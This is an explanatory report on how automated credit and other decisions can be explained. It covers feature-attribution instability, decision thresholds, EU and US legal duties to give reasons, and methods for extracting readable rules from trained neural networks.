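In one study's credit example, a model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender retrains it 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP, a popular method of dividing a model's output among its features, can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The study also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Averaging over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but it meant reporting some features as tied. A tie may be more useful to a reviewer because it shows that the data were not enough to determine which of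 the two features mattered.

Choosing a single model removes the instability, but several answers can still be defensible. US lenders must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine how to test whether such reasons reflect the model. One test keeps only the named features and checks that the model's score is maintained. Another deletes them and checks that the score falls. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a permanent job or a pension, and an applicant has both. The job passes the first test because it secures approval on its own, but it fails the second because the pension still secures approval without it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that the choice of test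 must be justified by the setting.

### Thresholds and the actions attached to them

A threshold is the easiest of these norms to read. The earlier formula, which set the threshold t from the lender's loss D on a default and its lost profit R on a wrongly refused customer, also works backwards:

D / R = t / (1 − t).

A lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment acts as if one default cost as much as nine lost customers. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) states such a ratio openly for donated kidneys. Its model estimates the probability that a kidney should stay in the standard allocation sequence. Wrongly keeping a kidney there counts as twice as bad as wrongly taking one out, so the threshold for keeping it there is 2/3. The paper also specifies six other ratios, so readers who disagree with this one can look at the others.

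According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), people who set thresholds in practice have generally not based them on this kind of calculation, and researchers have commonly recommended one half. A lender that uses one half treats a default and a lost customer as equally bad, even if no one there believes they are.

Operators sometimes describe an automated action as too minor to count as a decision. *When is a decision automated?* recounts that the UK Home Office said its visa-streaming tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But if officials examine one stream with more suspicion than another, allocation affects who gets a visa. The Home Office promised in August 2020 to stop using the tool, before a court could hear a challenge to it, and the full details of the algorithm are still unknown.

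### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people lack the training to read code. Some models combine so many features, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow them.

The remedy depends on why people can't see the rules. A lender's threshold is usually secret, but anyone could understand it if it were published. Ana can't read a hand-written program of 10,000 lines, but a programmer she hired could explain it to her. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would end the secrecy, but nearly all readers, including experts, would understand its decisions no better.

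The patient algorithm fits none of these descriptions well. The product was proprietary, but predicting cost was the usual approach in the industry, and a Society of Actuaries review had judged ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted it. The norm was simple and specialists knew about it. It went unchallenged because cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for need.

SCHUFA's new score is hardly opaque in any of Burrell's senses, because customers can add up the published points themselves. Still, vzbv (2026), the German federation of consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Customers can use the published points to understand their new score, but they would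 also need the old method to understand the drop, and neither method shows that the change was fair.

### Norms divided among companies

A single refusal may involve a data broker that decides what counts as a payment problem, a software vendor that picks the target and fits the weights, and a lender that sets the threshold. Each can truthfully tell Ana that others made the rest of the decision. The lender may never have seen how the broker computed a feature, and the vendor may not know what its customers do with a low score. This is why Bayamlıoğlu wants a map of the responsible actors as well as the rules.

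The same division can make a published rule irrelevant. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* reports that about 25% of its former industry-score customers had switched, including eight of the 100 largest, and that SCHUFA expected about half to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching. A loan applicant could therefore add up all twelve criteria correctly and get a score that her bank did not use, although SCHUFA tells consumers that they and companies now see the same score.

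### What an operator could disclose without opening the model

Ana's lender could answer many of her questions without explaining any of the model's weights. It knows what it told the developers to predict, which facts it collects and from whom, where it set the threshold, and what happens to people above and below it. To make a notice useful, the lender might tell her that the model predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years, that it estimated her chance of avoiding this at 76%, that the lender requires 80%, and that a caseworker will look again at anyone above 70% who asks.

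With those figures, Ana would know to argue that the lender is too strict, or to point to some fact that might move her up four points. If her figure were 30%, it would make more sense to look for a serious error in her data or to question the prediction. The lender should also say who chose 80% and why, because an applicant cannot otherwise tell whether that figure reflects a considered judgement about losses or is a default setting.

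Lenders may reasonably object that disclosing a model's weights would help applicants game the system, because the weights would show them what to change. The threshold alone would not show them this, but competitors might learn from it how much risk the lender accepts. Whether the law protects that information as a trade secret is a separate question.

The hospital's cut-off was a percentile, so it depended on how everyone else scored. A patient could drop below the 97th percentile without getting any healthier if other patients' predicted costs rose. She would therefore need to be told her rank and the number of places in the programme, as well as her score.

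## What does the law require a reviewer to be shown?

European law entitles Ana to an explanation of how her lender used her data, but it does not give her the right to read the lender's model. Since 2023, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on who owes that explanation and what it must contain. In cases involving public authorities, courts have sometimes asked for more, including the rule itself in words that a citizen and a judge can follow.

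### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person give their view, have a human intervene and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

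Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Article 15 lets people ask a company what data it holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals only help to interpret a regulation and create no rights. For years lawyers disagreed about whether someone like Ana could ask why a lender had refused her, or only how its system worked in general.

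Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision, so both articles clearly cover a lender that refuses Ana without human involvement. If a caseworker reads her application and really makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least" where Article 22 applies, so the lender's duty in other cases is uncertain. A lender that would rather not explain its model therefore has a reason to put a caseworker at the end of the process.

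### When the score is the decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies. The Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, arose when a lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman identified as OQ and refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to name the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

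If SCHUFA had been right that it made no decision, it would have owed no explanation of the score, and the bank could not have given one because banks generally don't know how the bureau calculates scores. The Court of Justice saw this as a gap in legal protection. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision whenever the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it, as German banks did according to the earlier finding about refusals.

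Besides the duty to explain, the ruling affects whether scoring is lawful at all. If scoring is an automated decision, it is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that any German law authorised scoring, since the relevant section regulated only the use of scores, not their creation. The Court of Justice left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law did so.

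The ruling makes the bureau answer for its inference rules, but not for the bank's decisional norm, which the bureau does not know.

The phrase "draws strongly" also leaves room for argument. Suppose a bank uses the bureau's score as one of twenty features in its own model. The bank can then say, perhaps correctly, that it does not draw strongly on the score. The bank must explain its own model, which makes the decision, but it still can't explain how the bureau computed the score. This could reopen the gap that the Court closed.

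### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused to sign or extend a contract costing €10 a month with a customer, CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this explanation did not let her understand how her score was produced, and that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h), or had at least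 failed to justify withholding the information.

That judgment became final, but CK still got nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had supplied no new information since the judgment. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed four things:

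- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

With these, CK could have recalculated her own score, much as SCHUFA's customers now can with its published points. In the expert's view, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that it was telling the truth.

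There was good reason to want such a check, because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, yet the phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. Either the information was false or it described a different calculation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to see.

### The "procedure and principles actually applied"

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise form that is easy to obtain and understand.

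The Court reached this partly by comparing translations. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish and Polish, and the Court decided the information must have all these qualities. It took "procedure" and "principles" from the Czech and Polish words for "logic". But it gave the most weight to the purpose of the article. It reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest an automated decision until they understand the reasons for the decision, and this settled the old dispute about the recital.

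Sending CK a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court also noted official guidelines under which a company need not disclose its full algorithm. The expert's list therefore asked for the formula, which the company might not have to disclose, but not for an explanation CK could follow, which the company did have to provide. The Court objected to complex formulas. A lender with a simple one could disclose all of it and explain it at the same time by telling Ana, "we count five facts and approve anyone with three."

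The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it enough for a person to be told how far different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call a similar case with the other outcome a counterfactual explanation. Ana's lender could tell her that any two of her four missing facts would have got her the loan, which would reveal almost the whole rule. With a model of 150 features, such a statement would be true of her case but reveal little about anyone else's, and it would not explain why the features matter. The Court offered this kind of statement as one possibility for credit profiles like CK's, so judges in other cases may well ask for more.

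In its provisional English translation, the judgment requires a description that lets the person understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but its wording fits better with the rest of the ruling, since a list of inputs would hardly explain a procedure.

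The words "actually applied" address CK's suspicion because they entitle her to the profile that the phone company received and require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why it differs from the one it showed her. A rule that fits a system's decisions may also not be the rule that the system follows, so a plausible explanation that matches CK's refusal would not be enough if the software had reached the refusal in another way. Bayamlıoğlu had asked for much the same thing in 2018.

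It is less clear how the requirement applies to a learned model that nobody can describe both briefly and exactly. A complete description is too long to meet the requirement, and a short one leaves things out. Suppose a lender summarises its model in ten rules that match the model's decisions for 95 out of 100 applicants. The rules are wrong for the other five, and even for the 95, the model may have reached its decisions by different rules. The judgment does not say how inaccurate a simplified explanation may be.

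The Court also did not give CK the means to test what she is told. The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can verify it. The Court answered that people may check their own recorded data under a different part of Article 15, so Ana can find out whether the lender has recorded her debts correctly. Comparing a person's score with other people's, as the expert had proposed, involves those other people's data, which the Court treated in the same way as trade secrets.

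### Trade secrets

Under a 2016 EU directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in its field, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet this test, and the threshold Ana's lender uses probably can too.

A company may believe that an explanation that meets the test would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. According to the Court of Justice, the company must then give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this because a state cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance.

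This procedure takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, which until then could refuse and wait to be sued. It also lets someone independent compare the explanation with the real calculation, even if CK cannot. But the Court said little about how to do the weighing. The Vienna judges had asked in some detail what CK must still receive if the secret material were shown only to them, and the Court answered that it depends on the case. A person may therefore have to contest a decision without seeing grounds that the judge has read. The judge may also need an expert to make sense of a formula, as the Vienna court did.

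### After the ruling

Twelve days later, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for the country's credit agencies to make the agencies aware of the special right to information about credit scoring. In a separate case, it found that another agency had violated Article 22 by automatically calculating a man's score and passing it on, and Article 15 by not properly answering his request for information. The agency had also failed to tell him that automated decision-making was taking place.

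Cases of this sort move slowly. One Austrian dispute about a score that a mail-order company looked up in April 2019 was before the Supreme Administrative Court in 2026. The Federal Administrative Court's judgment in CK's case was more than five years old when the Court of Justice told the Vienna judges how to interpret the article behind it. By then, an explanation could be of little use to CK, who had wanted a phone.

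In 2025, a Bavarian court interpreted the right broadly. It held that a credit bureau must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that business secrecy did not exempt it. This ruling is closer to the Vienna expert's list than the Court of Justice's answer was. The Dresden ruling on weights, since set aside, was similar.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. These conditions would be the three current exceptions, and the main change is to the first, which covers decisions necessary for a contract with the person. Today a critic of automated lending can argue that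 a machine's decision is not "necessary" if a loan officer could make it. Under the proposal, a company could rely on this exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

This would make automated refusals easier to justify without removing the right to an explanation in Article 15. Another part of the proposal, which might matter more to someone like CK, would let companies reject access requests as abusive if people make them for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could try that argument against anyone who wants an explanation in order to sue.

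The part of the package about artificial intelligence became law in July 2026 and did not change the GDPR. The proposed change to Article 22 is in a separate bill, which needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has its own right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if someone bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These are the systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those that run critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness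 or eligibility for public benefits.

This right covers more decisions than the GDPR's because the decision need only be based on the system's output. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by having a caseworker confirm each refusal. The lender owes the explanation even if it bought the model. It must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the model's logic. "Main elements" might well include a threshold, which the lender chooses, but a court would have to confirm that. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated refusals.

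It is not obvious when people can start to use Article 86. The act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which predates the latest amendments, gives that date for the article. But in July 2026 the EU passed Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III of the act, which define and regulate high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the privacy law think tank FPF, also lists only those sections of Chapter III as moving to the later date.

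Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. It could be argued that Article 86 applies to those systems anyway, because Annex III already lists credit scoring, and legislators who postponed so many provisions by name would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. However, Article 6 also exempts some listed systems because they pose little risk. If Article 86 already applied to everything in Annex III, it would cover more systems now than after December 2027, when the main rules begin.

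Under the amended Article 111(2), as published on EUR-Lex, if a high-risk system was in service before the date Chapter III applies, the act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. "Operators" includes companies that merely use a system. Every scoring system in use between August 2026 and December 2027 was in service before the later date, and changes made before then don't count. So even on the generous reading of "high-risk", a person refused a loan in that period probably has no enforceable right under Article 86. The wording is a little loose, because other parts of Chapter III started earlier, but recital 39 makes clear that the exemption is for systems that were on the market before the relevant provisions apply.

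The exemption continues after December 2027, so a lender that keeps using an older system without significantly redesigning it may never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Recital 39 extends the exemption to new copies of an existing product, so a vendor that first sells a scoring system in November 2027 could still sell the same system under the exemption in 2029. Annual retraining on new data can change every weight, but it is unclear whether this counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whatever their age, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

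### Courts that asked for the rule itself

Public authorities have long had to give reasons for their decisions, and courts have held them to this duty when they use software. The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, did so in April 2019 (judgment no. 2270). Software had assigned newly hired teachers to posts, some in provinces far from home, and neither the teachers nor the court could work out how. The judges held that this lack of transparency alone invalidated the procedure. They regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule written in an unusual language, so they required the authority to accompany the technical formula with an explanation that translates it into the underlying legal rule, in terms citizens and judges can read.

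In another judgment that December (no. 8472), the same court refused to let software companies' secrecy limit this duty. It reasoned that a company that supplies tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that goes with them. This approach is much stricter than the weighing of interests in CK's case, though CK was dealing with two private companies.

The Italian demand made sense for software that applied rules set by officials, because the formula could be translated back into a legal rule. A learned model may have no such rule. If the ministry had trained a model on earlier postings, its staff could have published every weight and still been unable to translate the model into a legal rule. A strict reading of the judgment would then prevent the ministry from using the model.

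In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. It approved the law on condition that the authority keeps control of the algorithm and any changes to it. The authority must be able to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority checking and approving the revisions. An authority also may not rely solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret.

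EU law requires airlines to pass passengers' records to police units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. In June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), the EU's Court of Justice held that "pre-determined" rules out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that such technology can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program picked out a certain passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective remedy in court. Even without such technology, individual review showed that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

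Passengers do not automatically get to see the criteria, because disclosing them would help the people the police are looking for. But during the administrative stage, passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

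How far these two rulings reach depends on what "self-learning" means. Developers train most credit models once, test them and freeze them until somebody approves the next version. Such a model does not revise its own rules, so the French condition about revision would not exclude it, and the EU Court's ban might not either. But the Court's worry about opacity applies just as much to a frozen neural network with a million weights, because nobody can say what its criteria are, even though they are fixed in advance. A court could require that a person has read and approved the criteria or, more leniently, accept that somebody has tested and approved the model.

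### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender may not simply say that the applicant did not meet the required score or its internal standards. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a caseworker.

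The official commentary on Regulation B explains how to find the reasons for a decision when a lender uses a scoring system. One accepted method picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose that among people who only just passed at Ana's lender, with three facts, 80% had a permanent job and 60% had no missed payment. Among all applicants, the figures were 50% and 80%. Ana has no permanent job and has missed a payment. Her job is the leading reason by the first method and her missed payment by the second, although the lender's rule and her application are the same in both cases.

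According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Ana lacks four facts, so her notice could list them all, but an applicant scored on thirty facts might get a different list from each method. The lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short or how long would have been enough. Ana would learn which facts she lacked, but she might reasonably assume that she needed all of them, when any two would have been enough.

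The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, has addressed learned models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague explanation by saying that its model is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders may not choose the closest item on the standard form if it does not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit because of where they shop would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The circulars explain existing law, so the duty to give specific reasons would remain even if the Bureau withdrew both.

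This duty is easier to meet than the Italian one and easier to check than the European one. The lender has to give only a short list of factors, which it can produce for almost any model, and can keep the weights and the threshold secret. But Regulation B requires the factors to be those the lender actually considered, and the conflicting tests described earlier showed that a learned model with overlapping features may have more than one defensible list.

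### The requirements compared

| Source | Who must answer | What the source requires | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | whoever makes a fully automated decision | human intervention and a chance to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | neither |
| SCHUFA ruling (2023) | a credit bureau whose score largely determines the outcome | compliance with Articles 15 and 22 | neither by itself |
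| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) | whoever makes a fully automated decision | the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | reasons in one case |
| AI Act Article 86 | the organisation using a high-risk system | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | reasons in one case |
| Italian Council of State (2019) | public authorities | the formula, translated into the legal rule behind it | general rule |
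| French Constitutional Council (2018) | public authorities deciding by algorithm alone | a detailed account of how the algorithm was applied to the person | reasons in one case |
| *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | police units checking air passengers | criteria fixed in advance, which a court can examine | general rule |
| US Regulation B | lenders | the specific principal reasons for a refusal | reasons in one case |

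## Can the rules be extracted from a whole trained model?

The Italian Council of State wanted authorities to translate the formula behind a decision into a rule that citizens could read. With a learned model, somebody first has to work out what the rule is. Computer scientists have tried to do this since the late 1980s, mostly for neural networks, by deriving if-then rules that imitate the trained model. They call this rule extraction.

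Researchers usually judge extracted rules by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same output as the model. Accuracy measures how often outputs match what really happened. A reviewer looking for a model's mistakes needs rules that reproduce them. For example, if a lender's model refuses someone who would have repaid, rules with perfect fidelity refuse that person too.

An analyst can look inside the network and turn its parts into rules, or run it on many cases without looking inside and fit rules to its decisions. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) uses the standard names for these methods, decompositional for the first and pedagogical for the second.

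### Reading the weights and units

Each unit of a neural network passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a simple function. Suppose Ana's lender used a single unit, which approves anyone whose sum exceeds 2.6, and training gave the five facts the weights 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The three smallest weights add up to 2.7 and the two largest to only 2.3, so any three facts are enough for approval but no two are, which is exactly the rule "at least three of five".

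Larger networks are harder to read because units in later layers take their inputs from other units, whose outputs have no names. Early methods treated each hidden unit (one between the inputs and the output) as a switch and searched for combinations of inputs that turned it on. Craven and Shavlik reported in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) that these methods typically produced far too many rules to understand. The methods found only "and" rules, and even the lender's single unit needs ten such rules.

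xDNN(ASP), Trieu and Son's system, works backwards from the output. It runs the training examples through the network and records what every unit does. A standard rule-learning algorithm then looks for conditions on the last hidden layer that predict the outcome. Each of those conditions becomes the next thing to predict, from the layer before, and so on back to the inputs.

Trieu and Son demonstrate this on a small network with two yes/no inputs, which outputs 1 if exactly one of them is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The extracted rules amount to this:

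- The output is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at or below −0.372, and 1 if it is not.
- That unit is at or below −0.372 if a certain unit in the first hidden layer is either at or below 0.223 or above 0.746.
- The first-layer unit is at or below 0.223 if both inputs are "no", and above 0.746 if both are "yes".

Nobody could argue in court about whether a unit's value is below −0.372, but the final rule here doesn't mention the units. It is "if both inputs are the same, then the output is 0", which is correct.

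Trieu and Son tested the system on two artificial datasets with ten features each. In the easier set, only two features affected the outcome. Five networks got 95.1% to 96.3% of cases right, and the rules extracted from them got 92.6% to 94%. In the harder set, three features affected the outcome. The networks got 90.3% to 92.3% right, but the rules got only 80.7% to 83.4%. Adding one relevant feature widened the gap between networks and rules from at most 2.5 percentage points to at least 8.2, and a lender's model may depend on dozens of features.

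Rules extracted from a network's internals may also fail to describe the network accurately. In xDNN(ASP), the rules for the last layer are learned from the outcomes recorded in the training data, not from the network's own outputs, so they can be right where the network is wrong and hide an error that a reviewer would want to see. Trieu and Son measure what they call fidelity by comparing the network's accuracy with the rules' accuracy. If a network is right in 96.3% of cases and its rules in 94%, the two could disagree in anywhere from 2.3% to 9.7% of cases, depending on how many mistakes they share. The rule set also grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son accept that it may be hard to inspect by eye.

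### Questioning the model: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's own program, TREPAN, can submit any case, real or invented, to the network and get back its decision. It does not use the network's weights. From the decisions it builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. Every path from the top of the tree to an outcome is an if-then rule.

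If Ana's lender ran TREPAN on a network, the program would go through these steps:

1. The network decides all the past applications, and its decisions replace the recorded outcomes. From now on the tree is learning what the network does, whoever actually repaid.
2. TREPAN picks the point in the tree where another question would help most. It multiplies the share of applicants who reach a point by the share of them whom the tree gets wrong there. A point that 40% of applicants reach, with 10% wrong, scores 0.04. A point that 5% reach, with 40% wrong, scores 0.02 and has to wait.
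3. To choose a question, TREPAN examines at least 1,000 cases. If fewer past applicants than that have reached the point, it invents more who fit all the answers so far, and the network decides their cases too.
4. TREPAN starts with the best single condition, such as a permanent job, and tries to widen it into a question of the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?"
5. A branch ends when the network almost certainly gives nearly everyone on it the same decision. The whole tree stops growing at a set size, which was 15 questions in Craven and Shavlik's experiments.

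The wider questions in step 4 suit a lender like Ana's. A tree that tests one fact at a time needs 19 questions to reproduce "at least three of five", but TREPAN can do it with one.

Craven and Shavlik tested the program on four problems. For comparison, they trained ordinary decision trees directly on the data with the well-known C4.5 algorithm.

| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
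|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| promoters (switches for genes) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on every problem, and smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. For a reviewer, though, accuracy and size matter less than agreement with the network, shown in the last column. On the promoter problem, the tree disagreed with the network in about one case in seven.

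Two parts of the design could also hurt unusual applicants. Step 2 favours large groups, so a tree may reach its limit of 15 questions before it describes how the network treats a small one. In step 3, TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, so it can generate impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. The tree then has to fit the network's decisions about them as well.

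### Shorter recipes and evolved rules

A simple version of this route now takes five lines of code, which *ReasonX* (2026) gives for its own explanation tool. The code trains a network, uses it to label the data, and fits a decision tree at most three questions deep to those labels. Such a tree is easy to read because it has at most eight outcomes. For Ana's lender, the best tree of this depth checks three of the five facts and approves anyone for whom at least two hold. If all 32 combinations of facts are equally common, the tree has a fidelity of 81%, because it matches the lender's decision for 26 of them.

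Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolve rules instead. Their program starts with 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it gives the same output as the network. It then combines the better ones and makes random changes, such as moving a threshold or deleting a rule. It repeats this process for 200 generations. In some runs, it also rewards rule sets for having fewer conditions.

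They tested NeuroRule on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. The reward for brevity cut the average number of conditions in a rule set from between 39 and 197 to between 1.5 and 13.9, and accuracy generally held up. On diabetes cases similar to the training data, the networks were right 72.6% to 74.9% of the time and the short rule sets 71.3% to 72.4%.

These figures measure agreement with the true diagnoses, and Kodavanti and colleagues do not report how often the final rules agree with the network. In one breast cancer experiment, they trained the network only on patients with fairly typical measurements. On the unusual patients, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the short rules extracted from it were right 92.5%. The researchers suggest that brief rules capture general principles and ignore noise, which may well be true. But rules that beat the network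 by 16.6 percentage points must disagree with it about at least 16.6% of those patients. Although a doctor might prefer the rules, a patient whom the network had misdiagnosed could not use them to find out why.

The rules are also less independent than they look. When several apply to the same patient, each adds points to the diagnosis it supports, and the diagnosis with the most points becomes the result. A patient can therefore meet every condition of a rule and still get the opposite diagnosis.

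NeuroRule can also work without the original data, which an auditor may not be allowed to see. It generates random patient records within the normal range of each feature and uses the network to diagnose them. The resulting rule sets were less accurate than those made from the original data in 17 of 18 comparisons and equally accurate in the other. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to the rules reproducing the network's errors on combinations of feature values that were rare among the real patients it was trained on.

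### An exact tree for a neural network

Exact extraction is possible for one common type of network. Its units, called rectified linear units or ReLUs, output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any applicant, each unit is therefore either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is ordinary multiplication and addition.

Take a lender whose network has two hidden units, with i for monthly income and d for debts, both in thousands of euros:

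score = 2 × max(0, i − 2) − max(0, d − 5), and the lender approves if the score is above 1.

The income unit is on if income exceeds €2,000, and the debt unit is on if debts exceed €5,000. This gives four cases.

| Income unit | Debt unit | Score | Approved if |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | never |
| off | on | 5 − d | never |
| on | off | 2i − 4 | monthly income is above €2,500 |
| on | on | 2i − d + 1 | debts are less than twice the monthly income |

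A tree that checks the income unit, then the debt unit, and applies the right formula makes exactly the same decisions as the network. It also follows the network's own steps, so it is much closer to the "procedure and principles actually applied" than an imitation fitted from outside. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exact tree exists for every network of this kind in which signals only move forward.

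The problem is the tree's size. Each unit adds a level to the tree, and each level can double the number of paths. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, points out that 64 units in the first layer produce at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. Even the modest networks behind NeuroRule, with 48 hidden units, could have 281 trillion paths. Many of these paths are impossible, such as one that requires an income both below €1,000 and above €2,000. Aytekin removed such paths from the tree of a tiny network with one input, which reduced its outcomes from 16 to five. Larger networks may keep far more. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, designed networks to exploit this doubling, so that M units represent a tree with 2ᴹ outcomes.

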